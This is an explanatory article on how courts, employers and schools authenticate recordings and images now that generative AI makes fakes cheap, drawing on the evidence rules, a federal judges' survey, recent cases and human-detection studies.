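# How courts, employers and schools decide whether evidence is genuine when fabrication is cheap

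## What authentication requires, and why cheap fabrication strains it

Authentication is the step in a legal dispute where the party offering evidence shows that it is what they claim, for example that the voice on a recording belongs to the landlord, or that a photograph shows the junction on the night of the crash. Courts require this step before a jury relies on the evidence. Employers and schools do a rougher version of it whenever they act on a screenshot or a voice message. Generative AI, software that produces new images, sound, video or text, has made authentication harder. Anyone can now make a convincing recording of something that never happened, in minutes and at almost no cost, and someone caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake.

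Lawyers call the party that offers an item of evidence its proponent and the party that resists it the opponent. Either may be the prosecutor, the defendant or one side of a civil suit. Admissibility is whether the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) may see the item, and weight is how much the item counts once admitted. In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jurors decide weight. Much of the difficulty with fake evidence comes from how American law divides the question of genuineness between them.

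### The federal rules

Rule 901(a), as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), requires the party offering an item to produce proof "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. The item passes if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. For example, a judge might think an email has only a one in three chance of being real. If a juror who believed the offering party's witness could reasonably conclude that the email is probably real, the authenticity objection still fails and the jury decides. States have copied the rule. North Dakota Courts, for example, publish a Rule 901 with a note tracing it to the federal text.

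The test is this low because of Rule 104, which governs the findings a judge makes before evidence goes in. Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee of judges and practitioners that drafts changes to the rules, sets out its two standards of proof in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether a witness is qualified, a privilege exists or evidence is admissible. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the proponent must establish the underlying facts by a preponderance, meaning they are more likely than not true. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on some further fact. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge considers only whether the jury could reasonably find that fact by a preponderance.

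Authenticity falls under Rule 104(b). *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a 2024 essay by Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter (its chief drafter), gives the example of a harassing email that seems to come from a supervisor. The email is relevant only if the supervisor sent it, and the jury decides facts that relevance depends on.

A judge deciding a question under Rule 104(a) may consider nearly anything, including material the jury could never hear. But to decide whether a jury could find an item genuine, the judge must consider only what the jury will have in front of it, so the proof of authenticity must itself be admissible. Capra cites *United States v. Bonds* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that the government could not authenticate records because its only proof was an inadmissible out-of-court statement.

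Rule 901(b) lists examples of proof that is good enough. Three matter most for digital items:

- A witness with knowledge testifies that the item is what the proponent claims, under Rule 901(b)(1).
- The item's own appearance, contents and internal patterns, taken with the circumstances, point to its source, under Rule 901(b)(4).
- Someone describes the process or system that produced the item and shows that it gives accurate results, under Rule 901(b)(9).

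Other methods on the list let a witness identify a familiar voice or let an expert compare the item with a specimen already shown to be genuine. The list is not exhaustive, and the party offering the evidence can combine methods. Once the proof satisfies any one method, Capra writes, the judge overrules an authenticity objection and leaves remaining doubt to the jury.

Under Rule 902, some items are self-authenticating, meaning they need no outside proof that they are genuine. These include sealed public documents, newspapers and certified business records. Since 2017 they have also included records generated by an electronic system and data copied from a device, if a qualified person certifies them in writing. The party offering such a record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

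A judge can still exclude an authentic item. It may be hearsay, roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. Rule 403 also lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time "substantially" outweighs its value as proof, a standard that favours admission. The rule can also limit how a party attacks an item. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

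These provisions remain in force, though Rule 104 may change. The committee finds the idea of relevance that depends on a fact confusing. It proposes to write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and to put all questions of relevance under one "could reasonably find" test in Rule 104(b). The public comment period runs from August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027, according to the District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands. The low standard for authenticity would probably remain, because Rule 901(a) states it separately and the new sentence in Rule 104(a) would not apply where another rule provides otherwise.

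### One video, from seizure to verdict

Suppose police are investigating a fight outside a bar. They arrest one man and seize a phone from a friend who was with him. The phone contains a forty-second clip that seems to show the arrested man throwing the first punch.

The officer who takes the phone bags it, labels it and signs a log, and everyone who handles it afterwards signs too. The log documents the chain of custody, which is the sequence of people who held the item and what each did with it. Rule 901 does not require a perfect chain. A chain of custody is one of several ways to meet the rule's low test, and the opponent can argue about any gap in it.

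Courts can act on the clip before anybody authenticates it, because Rule 1101 exempts search warrants, arrest warrants, bail and sentencing from nearly all the evidence rules. A judge could keep the man in custody partly because of the video, months before another judge hears any argument about whether it is real.

Next, a forensic examiner copies the phone's contents and calculates the clip's hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Any change to the file changes the hash. If the hashes of the original and the copy match, the examiner can certify the copy under Rule 902(14), and the prosecutor need not call the examiner just to prove that the copy is accurate. Rule 1003 then makes the copy as admissible as the original, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity.

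The log and the certificate cover only the time since the seizure. They show that the file in the courtroom matches the file that was on the phone, but not whether that file was genuine. The signatures would be in order and the hashes would match even if a stranger had sent the friend a fabricated clip the week before the seizure.

To link the clip to the fight, the prosecutor calls the friend, who testifies to filming it and says it fairly shows what happened, which satisfies Rule 901(b)(1). If the friend had refused to talk, the prosecutor might have relied on the bar's sign, the men's clothing and the messages sent around the same time, or on a witness who knew the defendant's voice. If the footage had come from a fixed security camera, with no eyewitness filming, the camera's owner could have described how the system records and stores footage. The defence objects that the video is fake.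 The judge can hear the argument out of the jury's earshot, but the objection fails if a reasonable juror could believe the friend. The judge then considers Rule 403 and any hearsay on the soundtrack, and admits the clip.

Even after the judge admits the clip, the defence may still present any admissible evidence that bears on its weight, under Rule 104(e). Its lawyer can cross-examine the friend about where the file came from, call an expert, or produce another recording from a different angle. The jurors then decide for themselves how much weight to give the clip. They must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt to convict, but no separate standard of proof applies to the clip, and an ordinary verdict does not show how they judged it.

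### Why the low test worked, and what weakens it

Capra defends the test by arguing that admitting an inauthentic item does little harm, because jurors who find it inauthentic will disregard it. On this view, Rule 901 exists mainly to stop jurors wasting time on items that are plainly not what the proponent claims.

The argument depends on jurors noticing fabrication. According to Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), the federal rules rest on an unstated premise that the people deciding authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough for the process to work. The committee makes a similar assumption when it defends its rewrite of Rule 104. The draft note quoted in EDRM's *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (2026) describes the jury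 as "in as good a position to determine relevance as is the court". That could be true of a good synthetic video and still not help, because the judge may also be unable to tell that it is fake.

When convincing forgery took skill and money, the premise was seldom tested. Few litigants could produce a false video convincing enough to show a jury, and crude ones were easy to spot. One member of Furman's committee pointed out at its May 2026 meeting that those who tried were also committing a crime. The retired federal judge Paul Grimm said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that fake evidence is old, but there was "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly".

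An image, recording or other item that someone makes or alters with generative AI and passes off as genuine is usually called a deepfake, though usage varies. Capra's essay confines the word to audiovisual material, but its opening examples include the digitally younger Robert De Niro in *The Irishman*, which nobody presented as real footage of the young actor. At the May meeting Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, objected to the word because other kinds of AI can also produce fakes, and Capra replied that everybody understands it. The passing off is what matters to a court. If a party openly presents an accident reconstruction that AI helped to make, an example from the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms*, the dispute is over the reliability of the method. The committee has drafted a separate Rule 707 for output of that kind.

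Cheap deepfakes do the most damage to the most common form of authentication, in which a witness vouches for the item. Cross-examination is meant to expose lying witnesses, but an honest witness who is wrong is harder to deal with. A mother might swear that the voice in a faked voicemail is her son's, or a friend who filmed a fight outside a bar might not notice that someone has since altered two seconds of the clip. The committee acknowledges in its notes that someone with first-hand knowledge may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. Such a witness has nothing to hide and will come across well. The threat of prosecution does not help, because a witness who believes the item is real commits no crime by saying so. Deepfakes also weaken proof from distinctive characteristics, since the software imitates familiar faces, voices and turns of phrase.

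Making a fake now also takes little effort or money, but checking a recording can mean finding the original device, paying an examiner and holding a hearing. The party with the genuine recording may have to pay for this. Software that seals a file at the moment of filming can help, but Capra notes that it makes litigation more expensive and doesn't help with videos taken off the internet.

There are good reasons to think the existing rules will cope. In 2014 the committee considered special rules for authenticating emails, texts and social media posts, and dropped the idea. Capra thinks that decision proved right, because courts applied Rule 901 without much trouble and refused to entertain bare claims that somebody had hacked an account. Shapiro argued in May that prosecutors and courts have handled edited photographs for years. The precedent is fair, but it fits some kinds of evidence better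 than others. A disputed text message usually sits in a thread, and the replies, phone number and carrier's records provide most of the proof. A lone audio clip may have nothing to support it except how it sounds. For now the committee has left Rule 901 unchanged, but it is keeping a draft Rule 901(c) on suspected deepfakes in reserve.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by accepting a fake or rejecting a genuine item. Kyla Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that the council's guidance for judges starts from these two risks. It links wrongful rejection to what commentators call the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by calling real evidence fake because everyone knows fakes exist.

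Demanding more proof from every proponent would keep out some fakes, but also genuine recordings whose owners cannot afford an expert or no longer have the phone. Only better ways of examining evidence can keep out more fakes and admit more genuine recordings at the same time. If a judge admits a fake, the opponent can still expose it and the jury can still disbelieve it, but jurors cannot correct the exclusion of a genuine recording they never see. This is the best remaining argument for a low threshold for admitting evidence, and it weakens as jurors become less likely to spot fakes.

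Admitting a fabricated item or rejecting a genuine one can hurt either side. One committee member imagined a defendant surprising the prosecution at trial with a fabricated video to discredit a cooperating witness, and thought the existing standard would let the jury see it. Rejecting a genuine item could also hurt a tenant whose only proof of a threat is a voicemail.

### Outside the courtroom

Workplace investigators and school discipline panels are not among the courts and proceedings listed in Rule 1101, so the federal rules do not bind them. They also have no jury, so they lack the division the courtroom system depends on, in which a judge decides whether to admit evidence and a jury decides what it proves. A manager makes both decisions about a recording, and has normally watched it before deciding whether to consider it. A judge sitting without a jury is in a similar position, but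 has rules to apply and lawyers on both sides testing the evidence.

Disciplinary bodies also have less money and less time. A head teacher may have to decide by the end of the week what to do about a clip of a pupil shouting abuse, with a parent insisting that a classmate made it with an app and no budget for a forensic examiner.

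## How often fabricated evidence has reached court, and how it was found out

How suspicious to be of a recording before anyone examines it depends on the base rate, which is the share of recordings of that kind that turn out to be fake. A manager with no particular reason to doubt a voicemail should treat it as real if one voicemail in a thousand is fake, but should check every voicemail if one in five is. For evidence in court, the closest thing to a base rate is a survey that counts how often litigants have alleged a deepfake. A few cases of proven or admitted fabrication add some detail.

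### What federal judges report

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges in January 2026 at the request of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). It invited all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialised courts, one for trade cases and one for money claims against the government. The survey asked whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake.

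The Center received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen judges had seen such a challenge, 914 had not, and two skipped the question. Ten of the fifteen had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most arose in civil cases. Of the thirteen district and magistrate judges who had seen a challenge, nine had seen them only in civil cases, two only in criminal cases and two in both.

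More than half the judges did not reply. Judges who have dealt with a suspected deepfake have more reason to answer a survey about deepfakes, so the rate among those who did not reply could be even lower.

The Center also asked the 914 judges who had never encountered a challenge whether they would require the opponent to make some initial showing before they looked into one. Of the 905 who answered, 745 (82%) said they would and 160 said they would not. Of the 745, 679 described the showing they would require, and the Center classified each answer by the minimum the judge would accept.

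| Least the judge would accept | Judges | Share of 679 |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit | 283 | 42% |
| An argument giving reasons for suspicion | 240 | 35% |
| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| More information from the proponent instead | 26 | 4% |
| It would depend on the case | 41 | 6% |
| Unsure | 36 | 5% |
| Other answers | 14 | 2% |

Most of these judges would require little support for a claim of fabrication. Only 39 would insist on an expert or sworn testimony, although one judge who would accept an argument still wanted a reason "other than speculation". Eighty-nine said they would look for a flaw in the item itself, such as a telltale glitch in a video, and 53 said they would look for an outside fact that contradicted it, such as proof that the person shown had never been to the place in the picture.

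Judges who had dealt with real challenges were less likely to have required a showing. Eight of the 17 (47%) had required one. (The 17 include two judges who skipped the opening question.) The gap between 47% and 82% is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few judges. Perhaps real challenges usually come with reasons, so the judge doesn't need to demand any. Of the eight who required a showing, three wanted a reasonable basis for the challenge, two minimal evidence and two an expert.

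Among judges who had not handled a challenge, 487 of the 889 who answered (55%) favoured amending the authenticity rules, compared with five of the fifteen judges who had handled one. Fifteen is too small a group to show that judges who have handled a challenge find the existing rules good enough. If experience made no difference and 55% of all judges favoured an amendment, a random fifteen would include five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time.

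### The disputes behind the numbers

The Center asked the judges who had encountered challenges to evidence to name their cases, and four gave enough detail for its researchers to look them up. Only one of those four cases involved a proven fabrication.

In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a civil case in New York, the parties disagreed about whether someone had used AI to generate or manipulate audiovisual material. The expert report supporting the challenge was late, so the court's April 2023 order shows little about how a judge would decide such a dispute on its merits. In *United States v. Sheffler*, a criminal case in Illinois, the lawyers at a 2022 trial argued about whether one side could show the jury a zoomed-in clip from footage already in evidence. That dispute did not involve a deepfake in the ordinary sense.

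Both disputes also took place before 2024, although the Center had asked about challenges in 2024 and 2025. Some of the fifteen judges may therefore have counted older disputes, or disputes about ordinary editing. The total of 24 to 28 could overstate the number of deepfake challenges, and it does not show how many of those challenges were correct.

For another of the four cases, the researchers searched the docket (the court's official list of filings and orders) and found no dispute about evidence. They concluded that either the judge had heard about the problem without having to rule on it, or the lawyers had raised and settled it orally.

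The remaining case, *United States v. Hernandez*, is much more serious. An informant in western Texas gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case against that person. The docket gives no explanation for the request and contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The details came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing in January 2026, when it was beyond dispute that the evidence was false. The survey happened to be open that month, and the committee might never have heard of the case if the hearing had been in February.

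How the government learned the truth is still unclear. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), an essay for a consultancy, notes that nothing public suggests a forensic examination caught the fabrication, and that nobody has established that generative AI produced it. The informant may have used older editing tools, or staged a scene and filmed it. *Hernandez* is therefore weak evidence about deepfakes, but it does show where any kind of fake can do harm. Most evidence rules do not apply at a bail hearing or before a federal grand jury, which decides whether to indict. A grand jury also hears only from the prosecution, so the accused has no lawyer in the room to question a recording.

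### A fake that a judge caught

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil suit in Alameda County, California, the judge noticed a crude fabrication. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who were representing themselves, had asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. When Judge Victoria Kolakowski read their exhibits, she suspected that nine of them had been altered or created with generative AI, according to the order quoted by EDRM.

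Two of the nine were videos that appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas, speaking. The face lacked expression, the mouth did not match the words, and the footage looped. The judge, quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, described the speech as monotone, oddly worded and lacking expected pauses. The plaintiffs had also filed a video of Haas that seemed to capture a real conversation, so the judge could compare the suspect clips with it.

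The judge then turned to the metadata, the information stored in a file about when, how and on what device it was made. eDiscovery Today (2025) reports that the metadata for one of the Haas videos listed an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's operating system. The judge pointed out that Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, arrived only with version 18 and needs a far newer phone. If the metadata was accurate, the phone's own AI features could not explain what was odd about the video.

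The mismatch alone does not prove fabrication. An old phone can film a real person, and someone who can fake a video can also edit its metadata, which is why the judge began with the words "assuming the veracity of the metadata". The looping picture and the contrast with the apparently genuine clip are stronger evidence.

Before dismissing the case, the judge ordered the plaintiffs on July 11, 2025 to answer questions about the exhibits in sworn declarations and to show why the court should not end their case and refer them to the district attorney. On September 9 the judge imposed a terminating sanction. DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025) describes this as a dismissal with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. They lost the whole lawsuit, including any part of it that honest evidence might have supported. The judge's stated ground, as quoted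 by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), was "intentionally submitting false evidence".

It is encouraging that the judge in *Mendones* caught the fake without special equipment before a jury saw it. But the plaintiffs made mistakes that a more careful forger would have avoided by using better software, leaving out the genuine clip and removing the metadata. Cases like this come to light because the forgery is poor, so we can't infer much from them about how often more skilled forgeries succeed.

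### When the prosecution has to prove the fake

A prosecution for making a deepfake reverses the usual burden, because the state has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the recording is false.

Since January 2025, it has been a felony in New Hampshire to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, defame or otherwise harm them, according to the text published by the state's General Court. A deepfake that leads to someone's arrest, as the Texas informant's material led to an indictment, is a separate felony, and the offender must also pay the arrested person's legal costs.

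The first person charged under the law was Jaxen Cole, known for motorcycle stunts on social media. Prosecutors alleged that Cole had posted a police officer's body-camera footage after digitally altering the officer's voice, The Laconia Daily Sun reported before the trial. In September 2026 a jury found Cole not guilty on both counts, according to Martin's *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

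Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, says the verdict raises the question of how anyone can prove that content is AI-generated when it looks almost real. The question is fair, but the Cole case is a doubtful example. The police held the original footage, so prosecutors could in principle compare the two versions word by word. By the newspaper's account, the law covers any digital alteration that makes a person appear to say something they never said, so the state did not need to prove that AI was used. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer said the post was satire or parody protected by the constitution, which is an argument about its purpose and legality. The not guilty verdict does not show which part of the charge the jury found unproven.

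A jury can acquit even when nobody disputes the fabrication. In an earlier New Hampshire trial, in June 2025, a jury acquitted Steve Kramer over robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, though he had admitted to creating them (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). The calls predated the deepfake law, so prosecutors had to rely on other offences.

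A Pennsylvania case better illustrates the difficulty Sandle describes. In 2021 prosecutors accused Raffaela Spone of cyberbullying and said that one of the videos was a deepfake. Several experts analysed it and found no evidence that anyone had altered it, according to Gizmodo. The prosecutors admitted in court that they could not confirm the video was false, and dropped the cyberbullying charge. By then many news outlets had been naming Spone for months. An ordinary litigant who claims a video is fake usually has far less money than the state to spend on finding out.

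### What a count of challenges leaves out

The Center's survey can only count a fake if somebody noticed it and objected, so the number of challenges can fall while the number of fakes rises. Suppose litigants offer 100 fake recordings in one year and their opponents object to 40 of them. The next year the software is better, litigants offer 300, and opponents object to only 30. Judges would report fewer challenges, although the number of unchallenged fakes had risen from 60 to 270. Challenges can also rise when nobody is fabricating anything, if more people start calling genuine recordings fake.

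Disputes that end early leave another gap. A landlord's lawyer might play the other side a recording in which a tenant seems to admit causing a fire. A tenant who knows the conversation never took place but cannot afford an examiner may settle, in which case no judge hears the recording and nobody files anything about it. A defendant who pleads guilty after seeing a video may never test it either. Prosecutors who come to doubt their own evidence can drop the case without giving a reason, as they did in Texas. Two judges told the Center about concerns over authenticity that faded before anyone asked for a ruling.

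The survey also left out documents, such as the forged payslips an employer might see, and state courts, which hear nearly all divorces and custody disputes and most criminal cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who told Law.com that family cases have become a hotbed for fabricated images. This is one judge's impression, reported at second hand, but it is plausible. Parents in a custody fight often rely on private messages and recordings that no outsider witnessed, and many have no lawyer to examine what the other side produces.

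Even with these gaps, the federal figures allow a rough estimate. If all 28 challenges were correct, and opponents challenged only one fake in every hundred, which is a guess, there were 2,800 fakes in two years, or about three for each judge who answered. A federal trial judge handles hundreds of cases in that time. Many of those cases involve no recordings, so fakes would make up a larger share of recordings than of cases. But fakes would have to escape notice far more often than this before a federal judge had reason to doubt every recording. For now, a federal judge can reasonably assume that an ordinary recording is genuine until something specific counts against it.

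The survey covered neither family courts nor schools, so a family court judge or a head teacher has less information to rely on. The circumstances of the recording matter more to them than any general rate, especially whether the person who supplied it stands to gain and whether there is an original to compare it with.

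## How well people tell real from synthetic media by looking and listening

Without an original for comparison or money for an examiner, the decision-maker has to judge a suspect recording by looking and listening. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier tested how well people do this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated.

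Overall, participants did slightly worse than chance, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. They scored at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated.

Legal training made no difference, which is not very surprising, since law schools teach people to question witnesses rather than examine images. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Doing the task made them less confident, but how much confidence each person lost had little to do with how badly they had done.

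### What "worse than chance" can mean

Someone who guesses at random whether each item is real or synthetic will get about half the answers right on any set. People who do reliably worse must be either relying on misleading clues or favouring one answer on a set where it is usually wrong.

Participants' scores in detection studies depend on which items the researchers choose. Suppose the researchers pick seven videos, five genuine and two synthetic. A participant who answers "fake" every time gets two right out of seven, or 29%. With two genuine videos and five synthetic ones, the same participant would have scored 71%. Individual clips also affect scores, because a genuine video shot in strange light may look fake to almost everyone.

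With 1,783 participants, the experiment measured very precisely how hard its 28 items were, but adding participants would not show whether other items are equally hard. The items covered four media, an average of only seven each, and seven other videos might have produced a score above chance. The experiment is good evidence that people, including lawyers, can be badly wrong about realistic items, but much weaker evidence that they would do worse than chance on the recordings that reach a court.

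### Discrimination and bias

An accuracy score mixes discrimination, which is the ability to tell real from fake, with bias, which is a general lean towards calling things real or calling them fake. A simple measure of discrimination is how often someone calls fake items "fake" minus how often they call genuine items "fake".

The table shows how well a hypothetical school panel might judge 100 genuine and 100 fake recordings at first, after a warning that only makes it more suspicious, and after training that makes it better at spotting fakes.

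| | Genuine items called fake | Fakes called fake | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 40 | 20 points | 60% |
| After the warning | 40 | 60 | 20 points | 60% |
| After the training | 20 | 60 | 40 points | 70% |

The warning helps the panel catch 20 more fakes, but the panel also rejects 20 more genuine recordings. Its discrimination has not changed.

The warning looks harmless here because half the recordings are fake. If only 10 recordings in 1,000 were fake, the panel would at first catch four of them and reject 198 genuine recordings. After the warning, it would catch six fakes and reject 396 genuine recordings, which is 198 more genuine recordings rejected for two more fakes caught.

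### Photographs

Much of the research on how well people detect synthetic media is now out of date. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), whose preprint was titled *As good as chance*, pooled the results of 56 papers. The last search for papers was in October 2024, so the review covers none of the generators released since.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) report the experiment closest to ordinary disputes. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance claims, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators made synthetic images from the description. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

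Participants were right 64.8% of the time when they gave a definite answer. They mistook 34.6% of the fakes for real photographs and 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes, so they had almost no overall bias toward either answer. The share of fakes they caught depended heavily on the generator. It was 93.0% for Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% for Flux-2-Max and 48.5% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

Tan and colleagues call the results for those last two generators indistinguishable from chance, which slightly understates how well participants did. People who couldn't tell real photographs from fakes would call both synthetic at the same rate. Participants called real photographs synthetic 35.8% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro-Image's fakes synthetic about 13 percentage points more often, a small difference that is probably not due to luck.

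Participants were much more suspicious of some kinds of evidence than others. They rejected 51.3% of genuine receipts but only 31.2% of genuine photographs of damaged electronics. They also rejected more of the fake receipts, 70.9% against 56.9%. The gap between the rejection rates for fake and genuine items was about 20 points for receipts and 26 for electronics, so the main difference was a bias against receipts. A manager who feels that an expenses receipt looks wrong may be suspicious of receipts in general.

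Participants saw small images and could not zoom in, which made the test harder than real life. But the test used the first usable image each generator produced, which made it easier, because a forger can make many images and submit the best.

### Video and voices

In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people without professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. The designers who made the AI-generated clips chose the best of several attempts. All the clips were silent, and participants could replay them as often as they liked. Participants judged 60% of the clips correctly.

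Viewers identified 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, only seven points below the rate for the Veo 3 clips. The study used six clips for each method, so repeating it with different clips could change these figures considerably.

In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers took about 43% of the AI clips for real and 36% of the real clips for AI. This suggests a slight lean towards assuming footage is real, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude the opposite. The exception was natural scenery, where viewers recognised only about 48% of the real clips as real. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found a lean towards dismissing genuine video. The direction of the bias probably depends on the clips, so telling jurors to trust video more, or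 less, would be a risky way to correct for it.

People seem to tell real faces from synthetic ones somewhat better in videos than in photographs. *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study in which participants did no better than chance on photographs but judged about two-thirds of the videos correctly, apparently by noticing small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. This advantage will shrink as generators get better at movement.

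Results for voices looked more encouraging a few years ago. In a study of 1,200 people reported in the University of Florida's *Listen carefully* (2024), listeners told real voices from synthetic ones with 73% accuracy, although British accents and background noise often fooled them.

Recognising who is speaking is a different task, and the one that matters when a witness identifies a familiar voice under Rule 901. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), as summarised by Sarfraz and colleagues, found that people mistook a fake voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. A mother's familiarity with her son's voice may help her spot a fake, but it may also make her more certain when she is wrong.

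### Confidence, effort and training

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge can rely on inspection when the answer seems obvious. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier did not find that confidence tracked accuracy, but Tan and colleagues did. Their participants who rated their confidence at two out of seven were right about 30% of the time, and those who chose seven were right 82% of the time.

The two findings may be compatible. Someone can be more confident about the photographs they judge correctly than about the ones they get wrong, and still be overconfident about video overall. Even in the more favourable study, people were wrong about almost one in five of the images they were completely certain about, so a viewer's certainty would be a poor basis for expelling a pupil.

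Looking for longer did not seem to help. In the same experiment, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. People presumably spent longer on the harder images, so this does not prove that a quick glance is better, but it suggests that if someone is still unsure about an image after a minute, another minute of looking is unlikely to help them decide.

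Participants also did not improve over twenty images. Everyday experience may teach people even less, because nobody tells them when a fake has fooled them. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) proposes that this contributes to overconfidence, because people remember only the fakes they caught.

Training has had some success. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes an experiment with faces from StyleGAN, an older image generator. Some participants learned which flaws to look for, some saw how the software makes faces, and some did both. All three groups became more accurate than untrained people. But when a newer generator no longer produces those flaws, a trained observer may take their absence as a sign that an image is real.

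Reviews of the wider research are cautious about how much people's detection can be improved. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found an accuracy of 62.2% in experiments designed to improve detection. They called this a considerable improvement but warned against overstating its practical value. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) found that attempts to improve people's performance had mixed results.

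Some training only makes people more suspicious. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes an experiment in which participants received feedback on their answers. The feedback did not improve their accuracy or the match between their confidence and their accuracy, but it made them more inclined to think that later videos were deepfakes. A school that runs a deepfake awareness session before a disciplinary hearing could get the same result.

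### What warnings do

People may fail to identify a deepfake even when they know one is present. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which participants had to pick the deepfake from five videos. 21.6% chose correctly, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. People who had watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something odd as people who had watched a mix of authentic and fake ones.

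Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied how warnings change what people conclude from a video. The task was similar to a juror's, though participants were not mock jurors and did not deliberate. They watched what looked like secret footage of a local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's unaltered performance, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. Before watching, they received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake.

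Participants then rated whether the official was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The table gives the average ratings from the second of three experiments, with 34 to 40 people in each group.

| Warning | Guilt, genuine video | Guilt, fake video | Deepfake, genuine video | Deepfake, fake video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
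| General | 1.49 | 0.73 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Specific | 1.29 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.88 |

Without a warning, viewers responded almost identically to the real and fake videos. A general warning made them less willing to conclude that the official was guilty, whichever version they saw, but it did not make the fake seem less authentic. Guilt ratings fell further for the fake, which might mean viewers could partly tell the two apart, but the groups were too small to be sure. A judge who reminds every jury that deepfakes exist could therefore weaken genuine evidence without helping jurors identify fakes.

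The specific warning changed how people saw the video, even when the warning was false. Viewers told that the genuine video was a deepfake rated it as more likely to be one than viewers who read only the general warning did. A false warning had no clear effect in the third experiment, where a social media influencer known for being vegan confessed to eating meat.

The true warning also failed to remove all of the fake video's influence. A control group watched the video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, and rated the official's guilt at −0.29. People who read that the confession was fake before hearing it rated his guilt at 0.62. Even participants who believed the warning tended to rely on what the official said in the fake video.

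This casts doubt on Capra's assumption that jurors will disregard an item they find inauthentic. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that, because the official was fictional, participants may instead have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. In a real trial, jurors would also hear lawyers explain why the fake proves nothing, and might wonder why anyone would frame the defendant. Capra's assumption may still hold in court, but it needs to be tested there.

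### What jurors do with an expert

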